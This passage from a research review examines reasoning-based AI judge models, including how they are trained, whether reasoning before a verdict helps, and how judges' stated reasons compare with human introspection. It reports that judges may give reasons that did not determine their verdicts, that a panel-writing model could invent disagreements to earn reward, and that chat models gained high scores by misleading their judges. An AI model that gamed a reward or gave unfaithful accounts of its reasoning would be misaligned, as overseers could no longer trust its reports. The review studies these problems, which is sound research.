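| DeepSeek-GRM | 1.27 million fine-tuning examples, then 237,000 for reinforcement learning | Highest score for the best answer | Average of 69.9 on RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE, April 2025 |
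| RM-R1 | 8,700 distilled traces, then public chat, code and mathematics preferences | Right verdict | Average of 81.2 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, May 2025 |
| J1 | 22,000 synthetic pairs | Right verdict | 69.6% on PPE, May 2025 |

PandaLM is a set of about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general reasoning model, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 72.48 on PandaLM, although it agreed with the human labels slightly more often than JudgeLRM did. RM-R1's average was a little higher, at 81.5, when Chen, Li and colleagues skipped their own distillation and started from a model that already had reasoning training.

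The headline figures come from different tests, but all five judges have results on RewardBench. J1 scored 93.3% there and DeepSeek-GRM 86.0%, while Chen, Li and colleagues measured JudgeLRM at 75.2%. These judges range from about 7 to 70 billion parameters, so their ranking is weak evidence of which training method is best. The comparison between EvalPlanner and J1 is fairer, because both used the same pairs and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. J1 did better on PPE, 69.6% against 67.9%, and slightly worse on RewardBench.

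Small differences between training methods may be noise. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, the 8-billion-parameter J1 dropped from 48.3% to 42.0% on a set of 205 pairs. But GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 should produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Unless their implementation differed from the formula, the drop probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

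DeepSeek-GRM improves when it judges each case many times. Adding up the scores from 32 traces raised its average from 69.9 to 71.0, and using a second model to pick out the better half of the traces raised it to 72.8. The second model learned to recognise good critiques from examples labelled by whether the final scores were right, so it too was trained on outcomes. When a verdict is the sum of many traces, no single critique explains it, and any one of them may have supported a different verdict.

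### What trained judges learn to write

Whitehouse and colleagues report that during training J1 learned to outline evaluation criteria, produce its own reference answer, and recheck whether the responses were correct. Its reasoning traces settled at around 500 tokens for pairwise judgments, where it compares two responses. They were usually 300 to 400 tokens for pointwise judgments, since it has no second response to compare.

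Some of these habits were in J1's instructions. Throughout training, Whitehouse and colleagues prompted it to produce evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer". They didn't prompt it to recheck its conclusions, so rechecking is the habit it is most likely to have learned from the reward. They illustrate these habits with example traces, but don't show how often each one occurs before and after training.

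Chen, Hu and colleagues also found that JudgeLRM's reasoning traces grew longer during training. When they added a small bonus for reasoning over 120 tokens, F1 on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34. Longer traces may therefore be a by-product of useful steps, with little value of their own.

RM-R1's traces look especially convincing. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without distillation praises the first answer for being comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, identifies some of the first answer's symptoms as atypical of the disease, and prefers the second. Chen, Li and colleagues describe this as faithful adherence to the rubric. The trace does show that the rubric, evaluation and verdict are consistent with one another. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, reading the trace can't establish whether the rubric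 determined the verdict.

### One model writes a whole panel

Groups of models that discuss a case can judge better than one model, but running them is expensive. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out the whole discussion in one trace. Three speakers first evaluate the answers independently. If they disagree, they discuss the case and may change their votes. If they still can't agree, a final judge, also written by the model, decides.

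The example traces came from a real panel of stronger models, which judged 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers kept about 8,500 traces in which the panel's verdict matched the human label. They fine-tuned the judge on these, then trained it with a variant of GRPO that normalises four rewards separately and adjusts their weights during training. The rewards cover the outcome, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. The outcome reward gives partial credit, for example 0.7 if the final verdict is wrong but most speakers were right just before it.

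JudgePanel is unusual because its rewards look at the discussion as well as the verdict. Here is what a trace with a correct verdict earns:

| What happens in the trace | Discussion quality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All three speakers agree at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| They disagree, and changed votes correct the majority | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| They disagree, and nobody changes their vote | 0.3 | 0.3 |

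Qian and colleagues intend the discussion reward to favour "genuine position changes" over cosmetic ones, but the reward depends only on whether a vote changed and whether the final verdict was right. Since the same model writes all three speakers' parts, it could invent a disagreement just to resolve it. It also receives the lowest reward for leaving a disagreement unresolved, even if the case is close.

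As evidence that the deliberation is real, they report that when a speaker changes their vote, the final verdict is correct 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with a baseline of 50% for random changes. But JudgePanel's overall accuracy on the two benchmarks is 91.3% and 87.5%, so its verdicts are about as accurate after a changed vote as they are in general. The discussion may still be helping if the cases that trigger it are harder than average, but the 50% baseline can't show this.

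JudgePanel performs well for its size. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct labels. The best specialised judge that Qian and colleagues tested, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 65.8%. JudgePanel was right in both answer orders on 68.0% of pairs. The real panel scored higher on RewardBench, at 94.5%, but took about twice as long.

At least one later judge scores higher. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) describes a judge built from a 26-billion-parameter model to help train a chatbot for Indian languages. The judge reasons about two responses before scoring and ranking them, and it reached 88.3% on JudgeBench. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its score fell to 83.7% because some traces were cut off before the verdict. Other developers have built judges that work as agents, for instance by calling tools. According to the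 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026), TIR-Judge is the only agentic judge it compares that clearly beats ordinary reasoning judges on RM-Bench.

### What an outcome reward encourages

Chen, Hu and colleagues write that JudgeLRM's reward design "promotes both faithful reasoning and accurate, confident scoring". The reward does check the scores. For the reasoning, it checks only that the text sits between the right tags. Two traces with the same format and scores earn the same reward, even if one describes what decided the case and the other makes something up. The same is true of the verdict rewards in DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1. (Some newer methods also reward the rationale itself, for instance for matching the reasons people give.)

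An outcome reward does put pressure on the reasoning, though. Write v* for the reference verdict. With a reward of 1 or 0, a reasoning text r earns p(v* | x, r) on average, and the average over everything the judge might write is p(v* | x). Apart from the scaling, its expected advantage is therefore

$$p(v^* \mid x, r) - p(v^* \mid x)$$

Training makes the judge more likely to write a text if it tends to reach the right verdict afterwards. In the earlier tram example, the judge picked B with probability 0.5 overall, 0.1 after praising A, and 0.9 after praising B. If B is the right verdict, the two texts have expected advantages of −0.4 and +0.4, so the judge learns to write about B's evidence more often.

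Over thousands of cases, outcome rewards favour reasoning that helps the judge reach the right verdict. Checking the figures will earn credit more often than it loses it. A remark about a short title will earn credit in some cases and lose it in others, because a title's length has little to do with quality. Reasoning can have a positive expected advantage only if the verdict depends on it to some extent, and to that extent outcome rewards encourage judges to write reasoning that they use.

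An outcome reward doesn't shape a judge's reasoning when the judge can reach the correct verdict without it. If the judge can tell from the essays x alone that B is better, the probability of the correct verdict, p(v* | x, r), is the same whatever reasoning r it writes, so every text has an expected advantage of zero. The judge may then keep writing whatever it already tended to write, such as praise for B's organisation. The reward therefore does least to tie the reasoning to the verdict in easy cases.

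A misleading cue creates a more serious problem. Suppose the training data include author labels, and the professor's essay happens to be the better one in 70% of pairs. A judge that relies on the label will get more reward than one that guesses, so training encourages it to use the label. It might write "the author is a professor, so A is probably sound" or "A is better organised". If both explanations lead to A equally often, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the honest one. J1's prompt probably makes the honest explanation less likely, because it tells the judge to be objective and not to favour certain names.

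Developers can weaken a cue's effect on verdicts if they know about the cue in advance. J1's stricter reward does this for position, because a judge that always picks the first answer will be wrong in one of the two orders and get no reward. After this training, swapping the two answers still reversed more than a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts, and the judge would have received no extra reward for mentioning position.

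## Does reasoning first make verdicts better?

Training with outcome rewards teaches a judge to write reasoning that tends to end in the right verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge needed the reasoning to get there. Researchers have tested this several times by running the same judge on the same cases with and without reasoning, and the results conflict. Reasoning usually helps a small judge choose between two answers, especially when one contains a hard-to-find mistake. It often hurts when the judge scores each answer and the researchers read the score from its token probabilities.

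### Turning thinking on and off

Qwen3 models can run with or without a separate reasoning block, which makes them convenient for this test. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small ones (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The prompt was the same with thinking on and off. They also tried to improve the non-thinking judge by other means: a rubric, seven worked examples, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the results for the largest model, as percentages of correct verdicts:

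| 4-billion-parameter judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Off, with seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

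Thinking added about ten points on average and used less than twice as much compute. The gain was almost zero on Chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. It was largest on the Reasoning pairs, which are mathematics and code problems, where a judge can check an answer by working through the problem.

The exception is safety, where a rubric beat thinking by almost eight points with this model and by almost thirteen with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The safety rubrics specified what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. Because these are policy choices, a judge can't work them out by thinking longer.

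The smallest model's results show that thinking doesn't make a reliable judge of a model that is too weak for the task. With thinking, the model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but on Chat Hard and Safety it stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested how easily they could change the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdict by swapping the order of the answers or adding a sentence, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. After a swap, the judge kept its verdict in 91.3% of cases with thinking on and 83.4% with it off. With the claim about popular opinion, the figures were 91.8% and 86.6%. But on Chat Hard, telling the judge who had written an answer (ChatGPT, say, or a human expert) changed its verdict slightly more often with thinking on.

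### Consistency without an answer key

All of these accuracy figures depend on reference labels, which may be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* needs no labels because it tests whether a judge agrees with itself. The researchers collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking. (If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits.) Each conflicting pair needs at least one change, and for most judges these changes make up nearly all of the second measure, so the first is enough here.

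There were two versions of the test. In the easy one, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were close in quality. The judges first explained and then decided, using the familiar MT-Bench prompt. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. The table gives the percentage of conflicting pairs for six of the thirteen judges:

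| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard pairs, the split was seven to six. The researchers conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while the best ones don't and may even improve without it.

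That fits Llama-3.1-8B and, on the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B, which got worse by more than half. It doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini, a small model that improved, or Qwen3-4B, which hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor example of a strong judge, because with explanations it was less consistent on the hard pairs than Qwen3-30B. So the effect varies a lot between judges, and ability explains only some of the variation.

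Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, is a poor test of the claim because it is a reasoning model. A prompt that forbids an explanation in the output doesn't necessarily stop it from reasoning in a separate block. Its results barely changed, perhaps because it was reasoning both times.

More reasoning text did not always make verdicts more consistent. Turning up the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved consistency only slightly. The researchers also tried a debate, in which several copies of one model play different characters and argue about the answers. On the hard pairs, a debate between copies of Qwen3-30B left 51.8% of pairs in conflict, compared with 64.9% when the model gave only a verdict and 41.3% when it gave a single explanation.

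A simpler change helped more: conflicts fell by 16.1% when judges wrote a rubric once per question and used it for every pair. The researchers think that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, these shifts are part of the problem with reasoning afresh about each pair.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by declaring every pair a tie. Across the thirteen judges, those with more conflicts also made more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89), but reducing a particular judge's conflicts may not make it more accurate.

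Repeating the same prompt is an even weaker check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when they saw the same case again, yet they had the strongest position bias, measured as how far the first answer's win rate departs from one half. Reasoning models and frontier models generally had less bias, but Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would all stay under 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, higher than the much older GPT-4o's 0.045.

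### How reasoning narrows a score

The main evidence against reasoning first comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The paper tested GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. It also compared using the judge's most likely score from 1 to 9, which the judge would normally print, with using the probability-weighted mean of the scores, as G-Eval does.

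Four judges scored answers singly and in pairs, on the four parts of RewardBench and on MT-Bench. With the mean, they did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For answers scored singly on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the printed score. Most of the accuracy these judges lost by explaining first therefore came from losing information that a printed score leaves out anyway.

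A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a judge that doesn't explain itself gives two answers these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

The printed scores tie at 7, but the means of the judge's score probabilities put A ahead, because the judge gave more weight to scores above 7 for A and below 7 for B. If the judge first writes a few sentences about each answer and ends both times with "this deserves a 7", the probability of 7 is close to 1 for both answers. Both means are then about 7.0, and the preference for A disappears.

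Ties like this are common. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores were tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and comparing the mean scores gave the right answer on 69% of those pairs. With an explanation, the probabilities were less spread out across scores in every setting the researchers measured. GPT-4o's average standard deviation on the nine-point scale fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.3. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same effect in Constitutional AI and dealt with it by clamping the probabilities.

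Averaging over many runs might still recover the preference for A, because the judge could have written other explanations that led to different scores. If 40% of the explanations for A ended in an 8 and 40% of those for B ended in a 6, with the rest ending in a 7, the averages would return to 7.4 and 6.6. Even a single run of each would put A ahead 64% of the time and produce a tie the other 36%. The researchers generated only the single most likely explanation and say they did not test averaging over many runs. DeepSeek-GRM improved when it added up scores from 32 traces, which suggests that averaging would have helped.

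The result reversed when the judges had to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench, and Prometheus-2-7B fell from 69.7% to 48.8%. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Its developers had trained it to write feedback before a verdict, so the verdict-only format was probably unfamiliar, which may explain the low score. GPT-4o did better without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% versus 88.6%) but slightly better with one on MT-Bench.

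Working through intermediate steps didn't help GPT-4o rank longer lists either. It was more accurate when it wrote the ranking directly than when it compared every pair of answers first, on both MT-Bench (86.8% against 83.7%) and RM-Bench (69.9% against 62.4%).

These results are limited because the researchers tried only one explanation prompt per format and tested four judges, all from 2024 and none of them reasoning models.

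### Long lists of rules

Written reasoning might help most when a judge has many rules to apply, because the judge could work through them one at a time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read 500 conversations. Each judge checked every rule in a separate run and then all 57 at once.

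A reply that breaks one rule breaks the list, so the two procedures should agree. Write $Y_i$ for the judge's verdict on rule $i$ alone, with 1 for a violation, 0 for none and ½ for unsure, and $Y_C$ for its verdict on the whole list. The judge is consistent if

$$Y_C = \max_i Y_i$$

The judges broke this condition in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. With all 57, they almost always broke it by passing something they had flagged when given the rule alone.

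Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply calls it generally safe, gives a dose and says "I'd probably try it". When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule against regulated advice, it found a violation because the reply gave a dose and a personal recommendation for a child. When it checked all 57 rules, it considered the same point but found no violation. In another case, a chatbot tells a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from her drunker husband. Given only the rule on illicit behaviour, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that this encouraged drunk driving. Given the full list, it wrote that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

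Part of the growth with longer lists follows from arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, and the errors were independent, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. A judge reading the whole list might then be right to find no violations. Liao and colleagues can't settle this because they have no correct answers to compare against and measure only whether a judge agrees with itself. But they also compared the verdicts rule by rule, where false alarms can't accumulate across rules. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a significant change, nearly always toward leniency. The biggest changes included style rules such as "Be warm" and rules that OpenAI ranks as impossible to override.

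The researchers then asked the judges to reason in a more orderly way. One prompt encouraged them to go through every rule, and another, stricter prompt required a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict. Compared with a plain prompt, the stricter one made three judges more consistent but made Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B less consistent.

The reason seems to be that the judges were already combining their individual verdicts correctly. Under the strict prompt, the overall verdict almost always matched the list above it. The individual verdicts had changed, and going through the rules in order doesn't prevent that. In the melatonin case, "I don't see major violations here" appears in the summary of Haiku's reasoning before Haiku turns to the 57 rules and marks most of them "no". The list may have recorded an overall impression that Haiku had already formed.

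Training worked better than prompting. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full list of rules matched its separate verdicts. The model's inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations, while its reasoning grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200 and covered each rule in more depth.

### Judges as training signals

A judge that scores a fixed set of answers well may still train a model badly, because the model keeps producing new kinds of answers during training. Liu and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some learned to give the score directly, while others learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning as well and then went through reinforcement learning. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training chat models,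 and the reference judge graded those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Before any of this training, most of the Qwen3 models agreed better with the reference judge when they reasoned. After it, the gap was much smaller. The difference in how well they worked as teachers was large:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the chat models it trained |
|---|---|---|
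| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High at the end |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. It predicts the last column poorly. The judge with the highest agreement failed as a teacher, while the one with the lowest succeeded.

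Reasoning alone wasn't enough either, since the judge that had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning failed in the same way as the non-reasoning ones. The successful judges all had access to the reference judge's own reasoning traces. Longer traces also worked better. When Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge on traces that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. The judge trained on the longest traces also produced the chat models that the reference judge rated highest.

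However, the chat models eventually won these high scores by misleading the judges, including the reference judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copied reasoning helps a small judge agree with a larger one, even on unfamiliar answers, but not that the small judge recognises good answers, because it also repeats the larger judge's mistakes.

### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most on the mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench. With thinking, the accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge on these pairs rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. In the work on score distributions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 81.9% to 70.2% when it explained before judging.

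The effect of explaining first depends largely on the form of the verdict. The 70.2% is for answers scored one at a time and compared by their mean scores. In that format, explaining first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12 points. When the model instead had to name the better answer in the same pairs, explaining first raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%. A small judge seems to have difficulty comparing two long answers in a single step, and an explanation lets it work through the comparison. Scoring one answer is easier, and there the explanation mostly replaces a graded judgment with a round number.

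The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Llama wrote a brief explanation because the prompt asked for one, whereas Qwen3's developers had trained it to work through problems at length. A few sentences are enough to commit a judge to a verdict but may be too few to find an error in a proof. This would also fit the weak results Liu and colleagues got from 43-token traces.

Reasoning first should then help most on tasks where there is an error to find. Figures from Norman and colleagues suggest this, though they compare different models and so can't isolate the effect of reasoning. On MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people liked better, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label 84.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no trained reasoning mode, 84.1%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct, Gemini matched 96.4% of the time and Llama 66.4%, a gap that testing on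 MT-Bench alone would have missed.

Whether reasoning helps depends on more than a judge's size. Reasoning helped the small judges most when they had to choose between two answers, but the smallest Qwen3 model scored below chance on hard pairs with or without it. Large judges sometimes do as well or better without an explanation, at least on chat answers they can already tell apart.

Narrower scores do little harm on a leaderboard that records only who won. They do more harm when they are used to train another model, because the reward then carries less information about how close two answers were. Chat models trained with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges still got higher scores from the reference judge, so the reasoning judges' closer agreement with it seems to have outweighed the lost detail. Running the reasoning judge also took as many servers as training the chat model.

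### What better verdicts imply about the reasons

If accuracy rises by 19 points when only the thinking changes, the thinking must have changed at least 19 of every 100 verdicts. A judge's chain of thought is therefore not always an explanation added to a settled verdict. On the easy Chat pairs, where accuracy rose by one point, the judge may well have reached most of its verdicts without the reasoning.

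Accuracy is a poor measure of how much reasoning influences verdicts. An explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% and changed many verdicts, mostly for the worse. But if reasoning corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same even though twenty verdicts changed.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the judge's stated reasons determined its verdict. Suppose a judge comparing two essays about a tram line works out the line's cost, notices that essay A has it wrong, and picks essay B. The arithmetic improved the verdict, but the judge might sum up by praising B's organisation, or it might have checked A's figures so closely only because a label said that a student wrote A. Its accuracy would be the same in either case.

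The melatonin verdicts show the problem in a real judge. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a sensible reason for finding a violation and, with 56 more rules in the prompt, a sensible reason for finding none. The length of the list changed between the two runs, but neither published excerpt of its reasoning gives that as a reason for the verdict. Better verdicts wouldn't necessarily expose this gap between the stated reasons and what changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that judges and generative reward models can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons.

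## How closely does a judge's reasoning resemble human deliberation?

A correct verdict doesn't show that the reasons given with it can be trusted. Some researchers suggest those reasons can be trusted because judge models reason much as a careful person would. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that generative reward models reason before they judge, "mimicking human annotators' deliberate cognitive processes".

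One AI judge is based on dual-process theory, the psychological view that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one. The judge first picks the answer whose letter has the higher probability. If the two probabilities are close and other tokens are also likely, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt and the judge writes out its reasoning. With 8 billion parameters, the judge averaged 77.6% on three benchmarks when it always answered immediately and 84.2% when it always reasoned. Switching between the two gave 84.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning.

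Like a person, this judge saves its effort for hard cases, but that is little evidence that its reasoning on those cases works like human deliberation. Training rewarded only the verdict and the format, so it didn't favor human-like reasoning over any other kind that worked.

The claim that AI judges imitate human deliberation combines three claims: their reasoning reads like deliberation, their verdicts match people's, and they reach those verdicts by a similar process. Only the third could make their stated reasons trustworthy, and only if people's own stated reasons accurately reflect how they decide, which psychologists have doubted for about half a century.

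### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". In their best-known example, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They showed a position bias, preferring the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

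Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain why they chose a stocking by using general theories of what makes a good one, rather than by observing how they decided. Such an explanation can still be true if the real cause is obvious.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of this experiment picks the wrong target for introspection. A shopper, for instance, may have correctly reported that the fabric felt smoother without knowing that its position had made it feel so. The professor label in the tram example can work in the same way, by changing which merits the judge notices and writes about.

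The stocking study shows that position mattered across the group, but not which shoppers gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who did. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

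Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches. Raters who didn't know which choices were genuine found the reasons for switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for genuine ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so not every explanation was invented.

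Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but had not turned into a research program. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* gives evidence from pupil size and behavior that people covertly detect the switch. Some participants may therefore have sensed that something was wrong and played along, though they would still have been defending a choice they hadn't made.

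In both experiments, people explained themselves after choosing, so their reasons were justifications. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested what happens when the reasons come first. They had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyze why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who analyzed their reasons. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, Wilson and Schooler suggest that introspection drew the students' attention to salient but irrelevant features.

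In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute also made students distinguish less between the courses. Judge models that explain before giving a verdict can also lose fine distinctions, though for a different reason.

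In an experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later than students who had not. But reflection can also change a preference without making it worse, and the researchers acknowledge that the new attitude might even be better informed.

Other psychologists have argued more generally that reasoning comes after judgment. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then reason like a lawyer defending a client. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments, which would explain why people are good at finding support for what they already believe.

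Professional judges rely on intuition as well. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 252 trial judges in Florida three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. The judges solved 1.23 of them on average. This shows that legal training doesn't reliably lead people to check a first impression, though it doesn't show that judges decide cases the same way.

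### When people's reasons are more reliable

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thinking accurately when they say aloud what they are attending to as they work on a problem. They considered reports less accurate when people are asked afterwards why they did something, as the stocking shoppers were, because people may have to reconstruct the answer.

By this standard, a judge model's chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, and a justification is closer to a shopper's answer. The comparison is limited because writing out the reasoning often changes a judge's verdict, whereas a person who thinks aloud could mostly have had the same thoughts in silence. The reasoning can also omit a label that affected the verdict, as the shoppers omitted position.

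Having to give reasons can also improve human judgment. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Philip Tetlock (1983) had people read evidence from a criminal case in different orders and then judge the defendant's guilt. Evidence that came early usually had too much influence. This effect disappeared when participants knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but not when they found out only after reading.

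Participants seem to have taken in the evidence differently because they expected to have to explain themselves. Chiang and Lee similarly suspected that ChatGPT rates differently when it has to explain its ratings.

Mercier and Sperber also point out that people evaluate other people's arguments more critically than their own, so groups often solve problems that most individuals can't. A judge model working alone lacks this check, and so does JudgePanel, because its speakers are all the same model.

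### Human-like texts and matching verdicts

Judge models can write text that looks very much like expert deliberation, however they actually reach their verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court had found a violation. The court asks, in four steps, whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom of expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was proportionate.

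Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the court's own in 22 cases. Without any description of the four steps, GPT-5.4 included them 96% of the time, and the students rated its thoroughness on them 3.95 out of 5. When the prompt included an expert's description of the steps, that rating rose to 4.45. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case, and always guessing "violation" would also have been right 77% of the time. The experiment had too few cases to detect a small improvement in accuracy, but the more court-like reasoning did not produce a large one.

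Raina and colleagues call GPT-5.4's analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". They assessed only the published text. Before writing it, the model averaged between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of reasoning, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI doesn't disclose that reasoning. The researchers compare this hidden reasoning to the court's own private deliberations. In both cases, readers see only an explanation prepared for them.

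Judge models' verdicts can also closely match people's. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three judge models scored 80 summaries on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The panel's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ratings, compared with an average of 0.82 between each expert's ratings and those of the other experts. The comparison somewhat favors the panel, because taking the median of three judges removes some noise that one expert's ratings still contain.

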